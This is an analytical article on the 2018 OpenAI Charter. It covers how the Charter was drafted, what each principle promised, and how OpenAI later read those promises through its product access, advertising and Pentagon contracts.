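# The OpenAI Charter of 2018: What Each Principle Promised and How OpenAI Later Read It

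## What the Charter says and the organisation that wrote it

The OpenAI Charter is a one-page statement of principles that OpenAI, the artificial intelligence (AI) company behind ChatGPT, published in April 2018. OpenAI still keeps it on its website, alongside five newer principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026. The Charter begins with the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI roughly means AI that does most work better than people do. The principles for pursuing that mission fall under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation.

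When OpenAI published the Charter, it was a nonprofit laboratory with at most about a hundred staff. By the spring of 2026 it was a business worth $852 billion, and its founders were arguing in court about what they had promised in the early years.

### OpenAI in April 2018

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several other researchers and engineers founded OpenAI in December 2015. They incorporated it in Delaware as a nonprofit and applied for tax-exempt status as a charity in 2016, according to the Mon Valley Independent's *Documents show OpenAI’s long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* (2024). They said their research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, traces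 the nonprofit structure to a worry about Google, which had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. According to the letter, the founders did not want a company that answered to shareholders to build AGI.

Donors gave much less than the founders had hoped. In an email quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk proposed announcing a billion-dollar commitment and offered to cover whatever others did not. According to OpenAI, in the same article, Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million, and other donors together gave over $90 million. Musk testified in 2026 that he had contributed $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, and the open letter gives the total as $130.5 million. By comparison, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, estimated in January 2018 that DeepMind's operating expenses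 in 2016 were about $250 million, excluding computing.

The staff was small too. Brockman counted about 40 people at the start of 2017 and planned for 100 by the end of 2018.

In February 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk would leave the board but continue to donate and advise. Its stated reason was that Tesla's growing work on AI might eventually create a conflict of interest. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which includes many emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company, shows that he was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress. On 31 January he told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and threatened to cut back to almost nothing unless things changed. The next morning he backed Karpathy's proposal that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and be funded from Tesla's revenue. The conflict with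 Tesla was real, but OpenAI's announcement omitted that Musk had also lost confidence in how the others were running the organisation.

The remaining directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that in the coming months it would "articulate the principles" for its next phase.

### How OpenAI drafted the Charter

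Those principles appeared about seven weeks later. OpenAI described the drafting in one sentence on the Charter page, saying that the document reflects a strategy it had refined over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. No individual signed the text, and OpenAI did not list the people it had consulted.

In a long email replying to Musk on 31 January, Brockman listed four things OpenAI would have to do to keep the "moral high ground". It should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". It should work harder on safety, and let people know that it would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". It should give governments policy advice they could trust, and other researchers should see it as a provider of public goods. Most of this appears in the Charter in some form, and the phrase about fiduciary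 duty (a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit) is almost unchanged.

Brockman had put the duty to humanity and the nonprofit form in the same bullet point. OpenAI kept the duty in the Charter but did not promise to remain a nonprofit. The omission was probably deliberate. On 25 March, eight days before the draft reached Musk, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, reported that Altman was working on a way for large companies to invest in exchange for a return capped at 50 times their money. The Charter's sentence about needing "substantial resources" dates from the same weeks.

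Altman sent Musk the full draft on 2 April and asked for thoughts. Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. Before publication, OpenAI made two wording changes beyond punctuation and style. It replaced "assiduously" with "diligently" in the sentence on conflicts of interest, and it cut "creative" from the definition of AGI, which had referred to "economically-valuable creative work".

The principles have not changed since 2018. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, attached them to his testimony before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 18 April 2018. That copy, in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), differs from today's web page only in punctuation and capital letters. Clark told the subcommittee that the Charter "governs how we as an organization approach our mission", whereas on the web page it only "describes" OpenAI's principles.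 Staff seem to have taken the Charter seriously. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), summarising the journalist Karen Hao's reporting from inside the office, reported that the Charter had taken on "a quasi-religious quality".

### The promises under the four headings

The Charter's opening paragraph states OpenAI's mission and makes an unusual concession. OpenAI will try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but it will "also consider our mission fulfilled" if its work helps others to do so. OpenAI can therefore succeed without building AGI or earning anything from it. *Not for Private Gain* quotes a remark in which Brockman made the same point: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

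Under *broadly distributed benefits*, OpenAI commits to use any influence it gets over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all. It also commits not to enable uses that harm humanity or lead to an undue concentration of power. This covers "AI or AGI", so it applies before AGI arrives. The Charter then states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI expects to need substantial resources for its work, but promises always to act diligently to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

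Under *long-term safety*, OpenAI commits to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to get the rest of the field to adopt it. This principle also contains the Charter's most famous promise, the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for precautions, so if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is the closest the Charter comes to a measurable threshold, though OpenAI hedged it with "typical" and "might".

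*Technical leadership* is more an argument than a promise. OpenAI reasons that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI changes society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Since it expects AI to have a broad impact before AGI, it will also strive to lead in the areas that fit its mission and expertise.

Under *cooperative orientation*, OpenAI says it will cooperate with other research and policy institutions and that it seeks to create a global community to work on the problems AGI raises. It commits to providing public goods that help society on the way to AGI, which in 2018 included publishing most of its AI research. OpenAI expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons, and expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

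The verbs differ a good deal in strength:

| OpenAI's wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| "We commit", "we are committed" | Using influence over AGI for everyone's benefit; not enabling harmful uses or undue concentration of power; doing safety research and spreading it; stopping and assisting; providing public goods |
| "We will" | Minimising conflicts of interest; cooperating with other institutions; working out the details of stop-and-assist agreements |
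| "We'll strive", "we seek" | Leading in areas that fit the mission; creating a global community |
| "We expect", "we anticipate" | Publishing less; needing substantial resources |
| No promise, only a statement | The fiduciary duty to humanity; the need to be at the cutting edge |

The ranking is only a rough guide. OpenAI introduced all four headings with the words "we commit to the following principles", so a strict reader could hold it to all of them. A strong verb also means little when its object is vague. OpenAI is "committed" to public goods, but almost anything useful that it gives away could count as one. The promise about conflicts of interest has a weaker verb, but it is clear whose conflicts OpenAI means and why they matter. The Charter mentions publication, which many people remember as a founding promise, only as an example of what OpenAI was doing "today".

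### What counts as AGI

Two of the most important promises, on deploying AGI and on helping a rival instead of competing with it, take effect only when AGI exists or is close. The definition of AGI therefore matters a great deal. The Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the clear merit of depending on what a machine can do in the economy, not on whether it understands or is conscious, but it still leaves much room for disagreement.

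OpenAI did not specify how to measure "most" economically valuable work. A system that beats professionals at programming, accounting and contract law but cannot nurse a patient or mend a roof might meet the definition if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of workers. Under the draft that Altman sent to Musk, roofing would presumably not have counted at all, since it is not creative work in the usual sense. The total also changes as machines improve. Once software can do a task for pennies, the task loses much of its economic value, and it is unclear whether it still counts.

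"Outperform" is no easier to interpret. Suppose a program drafts contracts at a hundredth of a lawyer's price but makes a serious mistake in one out of fifty. It outperforms the lawyer on price but perhaps not on reliability, and if a lawyer has to check every draft, the program may not be "highly autonomous" either.

OpenAI also did not say who would decide whether AGI had arrived. This mattered commercially because OpenAI's contract with its largest investor, Microsoft, gave Microsoft no right to AGI technologies, so whoever could declare that AGI had arrived could change what Microsoft had paid for. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such claim, and in April 2026 they dropped the AGI clause. The panel was only a term of that contract, and for the purposes of the Charter, OpenAI is still the only body in a position to decide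 that AGI has arrived or that a rival is close to it.

### The mission, the Charter and the certificate of incorporation

OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a page on how to pursue the organisation's mission, its one-sentence goal about AGI and humanity. The Charter is often confused with the certificate of incorporation because lawyers also call a corporation's founding document its "charter". The certificate is the legal document that created the nonprofit under Delaware law, and it includes a clause stating the nonprofit's purpose.

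*Not for Private Gain* reports that, under that clause as it stood in April 2025, the nonprofit existed to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and not for "the private gain of any person". Because the mission is in the certificate as well as the Charter, it has legal force, and attorneys general can act against the directors of a charity who abandon its stated purpose. It is much less clear whether anyone can enforce the Charter's own promises, such as the stop-and-assist clause.

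People on all sides have used these terms loosely. Musk's 2024 complaint, as Fortune quoted it, described OpenAI's "charter" as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, which is the mission. At the close of the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo accused Altman and Brockman of failing to open-source their technology. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* attributed that obligation to OpenAI's "founding charter". The 2018 Charter contains no promise to open-source anything, so the phrase most likely refers to the certificate of incorporation. Earlier that month, a lawyer asked Brockman about the "original charter", and Brockman replied, "I think it is still accurate". *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported the exchange without specifying the document.

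### Three legal forms

OpenAI published the Charter as a nonprofit and has changed its legal form twice since:

- **December 2015: nonprofit.** The founders set up OpenAI, Inc., the Delaware charity that later issued the Charter.
- **March 2019: capped-profit company.** The nonprofit created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money in return for limited profits. OpenAI (2019) described the subsidiary's primary fiduciary obligation as advancing the aims of the Charter.
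- **October 2025: public benefit corporation.** OpenAI turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit beside the interests of shareholders. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

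## Benefit for all, read as access to OpenAI's products

In the Charter's first principle, OpenAI promised to use its influence so that AGI is "used for the benefit of all". It did not explain what benefiting everyone would involve, and the phrase has at least four plausible meanings.

Benefit could mean money. If machines come to do most valuable work, most of the income may go to whoever owns the machines, and other people will benefit only if some of it reaches them. OpenAI has partly provided for this by giving the OpenAI Foundation a stake in the business, which the board's chair, Bret Taylor, put at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). According to Energy Connects' *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era*, OpenAI also proposed in April 2026 that governments measure AI's effect on wages and unemployment and offer workers more help, such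 as job training, once these measures pass a set threshold.

"Benefit for all" could also mean that AGI benefits everyone because everyone can use it. OpenAI now relies on this reading more than any other.

A third possibility is that AGI benefits people who never use it, just as a drug benefits patients who don't know how chemists found it. The OpenAI Foundation has programmes of this kind, including work on curing diseases, public health data and AI forecasts for smallholder farmers.

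Benefiting everyone could also include giving them a say in decisions about AI. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone and that democratic processes should have a part in them. OpenAI has made some attempts to consult people. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), a group of outside advisers, heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations over three months, mostly about how AI could help their communities. ChatGPT had over 500 million users at the time, about a million for every person the commission heard from, and the commission could only advise.

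People can have one of these benefits without the others. A translator might use ChatGPT for free every day and still lose most of her income to it. A farmer who has never been online might harvest more because a weather service adopted a better forecasting model.

### From "not commercial products" to a billion users

OpenAI's earliest statements were mostly about distribution. In tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, it said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The 2018 Charter kept the goal of wide distribution, under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", but dropped the goal of even distribution.

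When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, it wrote that it could create the most value by working only on new technologies, "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Under this plan, OpenAI would first build safe AGI and then share the benefits with the public, partly through the nonprofit, which was to receive all profits above the investors' caps.

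OpenAI did not promise to stay out of the market. It began its sentence about products with "Today", and then said that its structure left it flexibility. Still, its plan to stay out lasted less than four years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and has since cited the product's wide use as its main evidence that it is benefiting humanity.

The change is clearest in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). That April, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied in May that it had "continued to deliver on its mission through freely available intelligence", and that more than 500 million people were already using ChatGPT. They also mentioned an AI tutor built with the education nonprofit Khan Academy and support for an app that helps blind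 people. The lawyers described a benefit that OpenAI was already providing through a product, whereas in 2019 it was something OpenAI would provide after it had built AGI.

In the Charter, OpenAI committed to have *AGI* used for the benefit of all, but in the same letter its lawyers described AGI as something it was still developing. Free ChatGPT may show how OpenAI would behave with AGI, but it cannot yet show that OpenAI has kept that promise.

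Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that OpenAI started as a research group and "became a product company" once its research was relevant to the real world. They now see the central question as how to make advanced AI abundant, affordable and easy to use, and one of their three goals is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

### The argument in three premises

OpenAI makes its case in pieces, in the letter to Bonta, in Altman's principles and in its posts about advertising. Put together, the argument has three premises:

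1. Useful AI tools make the people who have them better off.
2. Free and low-priced versions put those tools in the hands of people who would otherwise go without.
3. Sales and advertising pay for the free versions.

If all three are true, OpenAI's commercial growth is a way of keeping the Charter's promise, and not a distraction from it.

Altman's second principle is empowerment. He believes AI can help everyone achieve their goals, and concludes that OpenAI needs "to build products that enable this". Under his third principle, universal prosperity, he writes that people will create value and improve their lives if everyone has easy-to-use AI with a lot of computing power behind it. He thinks such access requires much cheaper computing, and therefore huge amounts of new infrastructure. Altman uses this to explain decisions that "look weird", such as "buying huge amounts of compute while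 our revenue is relatively small".

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* rightly noted that the principles also serve as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. An argument that is convenient for OpenAI can still be correct, so each premise is worth checking.

### Whether useful tools help whoever has them

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI presented its usage data as showing "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity".

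This treats use as benefit, but people also spend more and more time on things that do them little good. The sample leaves out anyone who sent no messages in the first 28 days, so it cannot show how many people signed up and found nothing worth doing. Still, most adults who keep returning to a tool for months probably get something from it, and OpenAI needs little more than that for the premise to hold for most users.

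The premise is weaker when applied to everyone at once. Some uses are competitive. If ChatGPT improves one person's job application, that person gains partly at the expense of the other applicants, and if it improves everyone's, nobody gains much of an advantage. Other uses can help people in one role and hurt them in another. A translator gains as a user but loses as a worker, and the loss can easily be larger. OpenAI's proposals on unemployment benefits and job training make sense only if it expects this to happen to a fair number of people. Altman also writes that governments may need "new economic models" for everyone to share in the prosperity, so he does not think access is enough by itself. He also warns of "corrosive societal effects" from the products.

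### How far free access reaches

By the end of July 2026, less than four years after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI had passed a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million, or about one in twelve, paid (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). The other 1.1 billion or so, roughly one in seven of the world's people, used it for free.

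The paying share has been rising, though by less than the headlines suggested. In February OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers, and in December it reported about twice as many, but the December total included business subscriptions. Adding the 9 million business users it reported separately in February raises the starting point to about 59 million and lowers the growth to about 70%.

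OpenAI has improved its free service. In August 2026 it stopped limiting how many text messages free users could send, though it kept limits on image generation, voice and other features (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*). It also gave them a newer model. According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *ChatGPT пропонує необмежені текстові чати для безкоштовних користувачів*, users of the free version and Go, the cheapest subscription, got GPT-5.6 Luna, while subscribers on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans got GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, Luna made 62% fewer factual errors than an earlier model and Sol made 68% fewer. Free users therefore got most of the improvement, although on these figures Luna makes about a fifth more errors than Sol.

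The gap is wider for agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In December 2026, OpenAI widened the release of Dots, its always-on agent, but only to paying users. If agents become the main way AI creates value, as OpenAI's plans suggest, free access to a chatbot will give people a shrinking share of what the technology can do for them.

OpenAI's June data show the fastest relative growth in Africa, Asia and countries with low scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index. This is good evidence that ChatGPT is not just a product for rich countries. But OpenAI measured growth against each region's own level in July 2023, so a region that started with very few users could grow very fast and still have few. The data also exclude the countries where ChatGPT does not operate, which OpenAI did not name. The largest is China, with about a sixth of the world's population.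 Laws and security concerns, as well as OpenAI's preferences, explain these gaps, but the Charter's phrase "all of humanity" includes the people who live there.

Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, and they acknowledge that its benefits arrived unevenly. The history supports OpenAI's argument less than they suggest. Private utilities supplied many people but saw little profit in running lines to remote farms, and most American farms had no electricity until after the federal government began lending money for rural lines in the 1930s.

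### Who pays for the free version

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertising would always serve the mission by making AI more accessible, and that ads would let more people use ChatGPT "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". A few days later Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said that OpenAI's mission was to benefit everyone, not just the "humanity who can pay", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

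OpenAI shows ads to users of the free version and of Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. Simo said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that OpenAI would keep ads away from users it believed to be under 18 and from topics such as health and politics. She also promised that OpenAI would always offer a way to avoid ads, but did not promise that it would always offer a free version.

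The business has grown quickly:

| Date (2026) | Annualised ad revenue | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Over $100 million | United States only |
| End of August | $1 billion | Over 40 countries |
| October | Not given | 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers to date |

The March figure comes from Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026), the August one from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and the October ones from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* counted 83 countries, not 89. An annualised figure projects recent revenue over a whole year, so OpenAI had not earned $1 billion from ads by August. In April it had forecast $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026, according to The Daily Upside. To reach that, it would have had to earn at more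 than five times its August rate for the last four months of the year.

A billion dollars a year is also small compared with the cost of the service. It comes to about a dollar per weekly user. OpenAI's computing cost more than $9 billion in 2025 by one estimate, against revenue of $20 billion, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Most of the money comes from subscribers, businesses and developers who pay to build on OpenAI's models, and investors cover the rest.

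Revenue does help pay for free access, but the advertising that OpenAI defends on those grounds has so far contributed little of it. The money also pays for more than free access. Reuters described the purpose of the ads as funding the high costs of developing the technology, which include training new models as well as serving people who cannot pay. OpenAI's published figures do not separate the two, and OpenAI would describe both as serving the mission.

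### The objection that any popular product would qualify

Not For Private Gain, the group behind the open letter to the attorneys general, published its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* in 2025. One of the statement's four signatories, Page Hedley, worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, when it was drafting the Charter. The group cited a March 2025 submission to the US government in which OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring "that as AI advances, it benefits everyone", with no mention of AGI, and explained that it was building AI to help people solve hard problems. The group argued that if making useful tools is the main way to pursue the mission, little distinguishes OpenAI from a conventional for-profit AI company.

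Google's search engine is useful, free to billions of people and paid for by advertising, so it satisfies all three premises. It satisfied them long before 2015, when OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit because they did not trust a company like Google to build AGI. If they had meant wide access to a good free product when they spoke of benefiting humanity, they would have had little reason to start OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that two days before OpenAI announced its ads, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its own chatbot, Gemini.

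OpenAI replies that no charity could have reached so many people. In the letter to Bonta, its lawyers wrote that GPT-3 (2020) needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 (2018), and that donations could never have covered such costs. The figures support this argument, since the nonprofit raised about $130 million in total donations and OpenAI's computing in 2025 alone cost about seventy times that. Anyone who argues that OpenAI should have relied on donations and still given a billion people free access to a capable AI system would need to explain where the money would have come from.

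This is a good defence of raising money, but it does not fully answer the critics, who object that the number of users would look the same whether OpenAI was pursuing its mission or simply selling a popular product. Under the Charter, OpenAI would count its mission as fulfilled if others succeeded with its help, so a person well served by a rival's free chatbot should count as much as one of its own users. A better measure is therefore the number of people who have good AI but would not have had it without OpenAI. That number is surely lower than 1.2 billion, though it may still be large, because ChatGPT set off the boom in which other companies released their chatbots.

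Decisions in which access and revenue conflict would be better evidence, but there is little of it so far. Keeping ads out of conversations about health costs OpenAI money, but it also protects the trust its business depends on. Removing the limit on free messages helped people who cannot pay, but it also created more space for ads. Reserving Dots for subscribers put revenue ahead of access, though an always-on agent may cost too much to give away.

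Access also leaves OpenAI in control of prices, limits and which model each group gets, while users can only accept or decline what it offers. The Decoder observed that Altman's principles contrast power held by a few companies with power held by the people, but omit a third possibility, a wide range of competing providers. Under that framing, OpenAI can remain a central supplier to everyone and still describe itself as spreading power.

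## The pledge against harmful uses and undue concentration of power

In the Charter sentence that promises benefit for all, OpenAI also pledged to avoid "enabling uses" of AI that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Both parts of this pledge are vague.

The first part of the pledge concerns harm to *humanity*, which is narrower than harm to people. Armies and police forces hurt people on purpose, and most countries want both. The narrowest reading would rule out only something like an engineered pandemic, while a wider one would rule out helping anyone commit a serious wrong. OpenAI's practice falls between these readings and relies on the law. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International that it prohibits illegal uses of its services, including war crimes, torture and mass domestic surveillance.

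The second part of the pledge is hard to interpret mainly because of the word "unduly". Every government and successful company concentrates power, so OpenAI must have meant to allow some of it. Few people would object if a tax office gained power over citizens by using ChatGPT to catch evaders, but nearly everyone would call it undue if a president used it to track opponents. The hard case is a lawful, elected government that gradually learns so much about its citizens that nobody can organise against it. The pledge allows OpenAI to help such a government if "unduly" means "illegally", but not if it means "beyond anyone's ability to check".

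The Charter does not specify whose power the pledge covers. The phrase "enabling uses" suggests that it covers OpenAI's customers, including states. But OpenAI uses AI too, and its founders had worried about Google, so a pledge on power that exempted the company building AGI would make little sense.

### The ban on military use and its removal

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited customers from activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then rewrote the page and dropped "military and warfare", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) first reported. Customers still could not use the service to harm people or to develop or use weapons. OpenAI first said the change was meant to make the policy clearer. It then added that it wanted to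 pursue some national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

The Charter does not mention armies, so OpenAI did not break it by dropping its ban on military use. But the ban had spared OpenAI from judging which military uses were harmful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the new wording left room to support military operations as long as the work was not weapons development "narrowly defined". OpenAI later did roughly that. Later in 2024 it called supporting American and allied AI efforts that uphold democratic values "essential to our mission". In July 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the Pentagon, for uses including "warfighting".

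### The Pentagon agreement of February 2026

Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI signed similar contracts that month. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to put the companies' models on its classified networks. It also wanted to use them for "any lawful purpose", according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred it from government use. A federal judge overturned that decision in August.

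OpenAI reportedly closed its own deal on 27 February. Altman called it "definitely rushed". The next day, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company set out three red lines and claimed stronger guardrails than in any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's. It also published extracts from the contract, which are more conditional than the red lines:

| Red line | What the published contract wording excludes |
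|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information; from 2 March, intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking decisions that need a human's approval under those same rules |

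The red line on weapons is absolute, but the contract forbids only what the law or Pentagon policy already forbids, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text supports this only in part. It gives a date for one policy, the January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing, but the wording on human control has no date. According to *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the legal questions, contracts do not usually fix the law as it stood at signing in the way OpenAI assumed.

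OpenAI has a better argument about how it delivers its models. It runs them on cloud servers, behind safety filters that it controls, and does not install them on weapons. This rules out the most obvious design, in which the model runs on the weapon itself, though a drone with a working data link could in principle take orders from a distant server. It does much less to limit targeting, because a model can propose targets from the cloud for people to approve. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US forces had used Anthropic's models to help identify targets in Iran. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

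OpenAI says its filters and security-cleared staff let it independently verify that the Pentagon respects the red lines. By July, it had also written that its visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited".

### The objections about surveillance

The first version of the contract left a gap that OpenAI staff acknowledged. American agencies can lawfully buy personal data, such as records of people's movements and web browsing, from commercial brokers, and AI makes it easy to turn that data into profiles of millions of people. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, said the original wording left "legitimate questions unanswered". He added that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

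On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibits "deliberate" tracking or monitoring of U.S. persons, including with commercially acquired data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

This was an improvement because it closed the gap for openly deliberate surveillance. Critics then objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) explained that agencies that spy on foreigners routinely collect Americans' data too, call the collection "incidental" and defend it as lawful. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the contract contained the NSA exclusion. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political committee that Anthropic partly funds, but OpenAI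 could have answered him by publishing the clause. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security work, wrote that she was not obliged to share contract language.

The amendment also protects only U.S. persons and nationals, roughly American citizens and permanent residents. American law allows mass surveillance of foreigners abroad, so the phrase "all lawful purposes" covers it, at least for any part of the Pentagon that may use the service. The Charter's pledge to avoid harm covers all of humanity, but OpenAI's most heavily negotiated safeguard does not protect most people.

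More of the documents came out in September, through a freedom-of-information lawsuit by The Intercept, which is separately suing OpenAI over copyright. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), OpenAI agreed on 27 February to embed engineers with the military, possibly in combatant commands. The government redacted all of the section that follows, headed "System Oversight". None of the Google or xAI documents has such a section, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the difference is only weak evidence for OpenAI's claim to stronger safeguards.

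*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document that requested a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely turn down a military request. OpenAI told Biddle that the document was a Pentagon draft and that the company had rejected the language. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted this within hours. If OpenAI's account is right, this is one of the few known cases in which the company turned down something the Pentagon wanted.

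### OpenAI's test for undue power

In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for national security partnerships, which included its fullest account so far of what concentrating power means. It accepted that AI can "concentrate state power" and wrote that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than unaccountable regimes or "a small group of private actors". In effect, OpenAI reads the Charter's word "unduly" to mean without accountability.

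OpenAI also argued that refusing to supply governments has a drawback, because power shifts toward authoritarian states if they have advanced AI and democracies do not. This is a serious objection to avoiding all military work, but it depends on the particular government being accountable. The Intercept pointed out in March that Hegseth had overseen boat strikes that killed more than 150 people without authorisation from Congress. OpenAI says it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership over "sustained or systemic misalignment", but it has not said what a government would have to do to trigger this.

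The July principles are looser than the February red line on the use of force. OpenAI will not support systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate" human authorisation, but it does not require a human decision on each action, and it allows work on targeting under closer scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls the Pentagon restrictions "consistent with" the new principles. The restrictions do fit the principles, but another military could negotiate a contract that permits more.

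OpenAI compares its method to common law, in which each decision becomes a precedent for later ones. It promises to share its precedents "with the company", whereas courts publish theirs. The number of cases is growing. In November OpenAI announced that it would give NATO bodies access to its advanced cybersecurity models, according to Anadolu Agency's *OpenAI, siber güvenlik modellerini NATO'nun erişimine sunacak*. The same month it hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise on national security. It has also hired a human rights lead, Sarah Yager, who says in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026) that what the military could do with AI "keeps me up at night".

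### OpenAI's own power

Altman put "democratization" first among the 2026 principles. He wrote that OpenAI will resist the technology's potential "to consolidate power in the hands of the few". This promise is broader than the Charter's because it covers the build-up of power as well as particular uses of AI. It is also weaker, because a company can resist something without preventing it.

OpenAI, with its billion users, is an obvious candidate for "the few". Altman describes it as "a much larger force in the world" than a few years ago, one that buys huge amounts of computing power, pushes to build data centres around the world and is bringing more of its supply chain in-house. Training or running the strongest models takes a great deal of computing power, and in the short run OpenAI's rivals cannot have the chips it buys. Altman again answers that scale will make computing cheaper.

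Some of OpenAI's conduct fits Altman's other promise, that AI labs would not make the key decisions alone. OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, and in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* it asked governments to require developers to secure their systems. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), it offered $5 million in credits for its own products, training and support to public bodies that oversee government use of AI. That is a fortieth of the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon contract.

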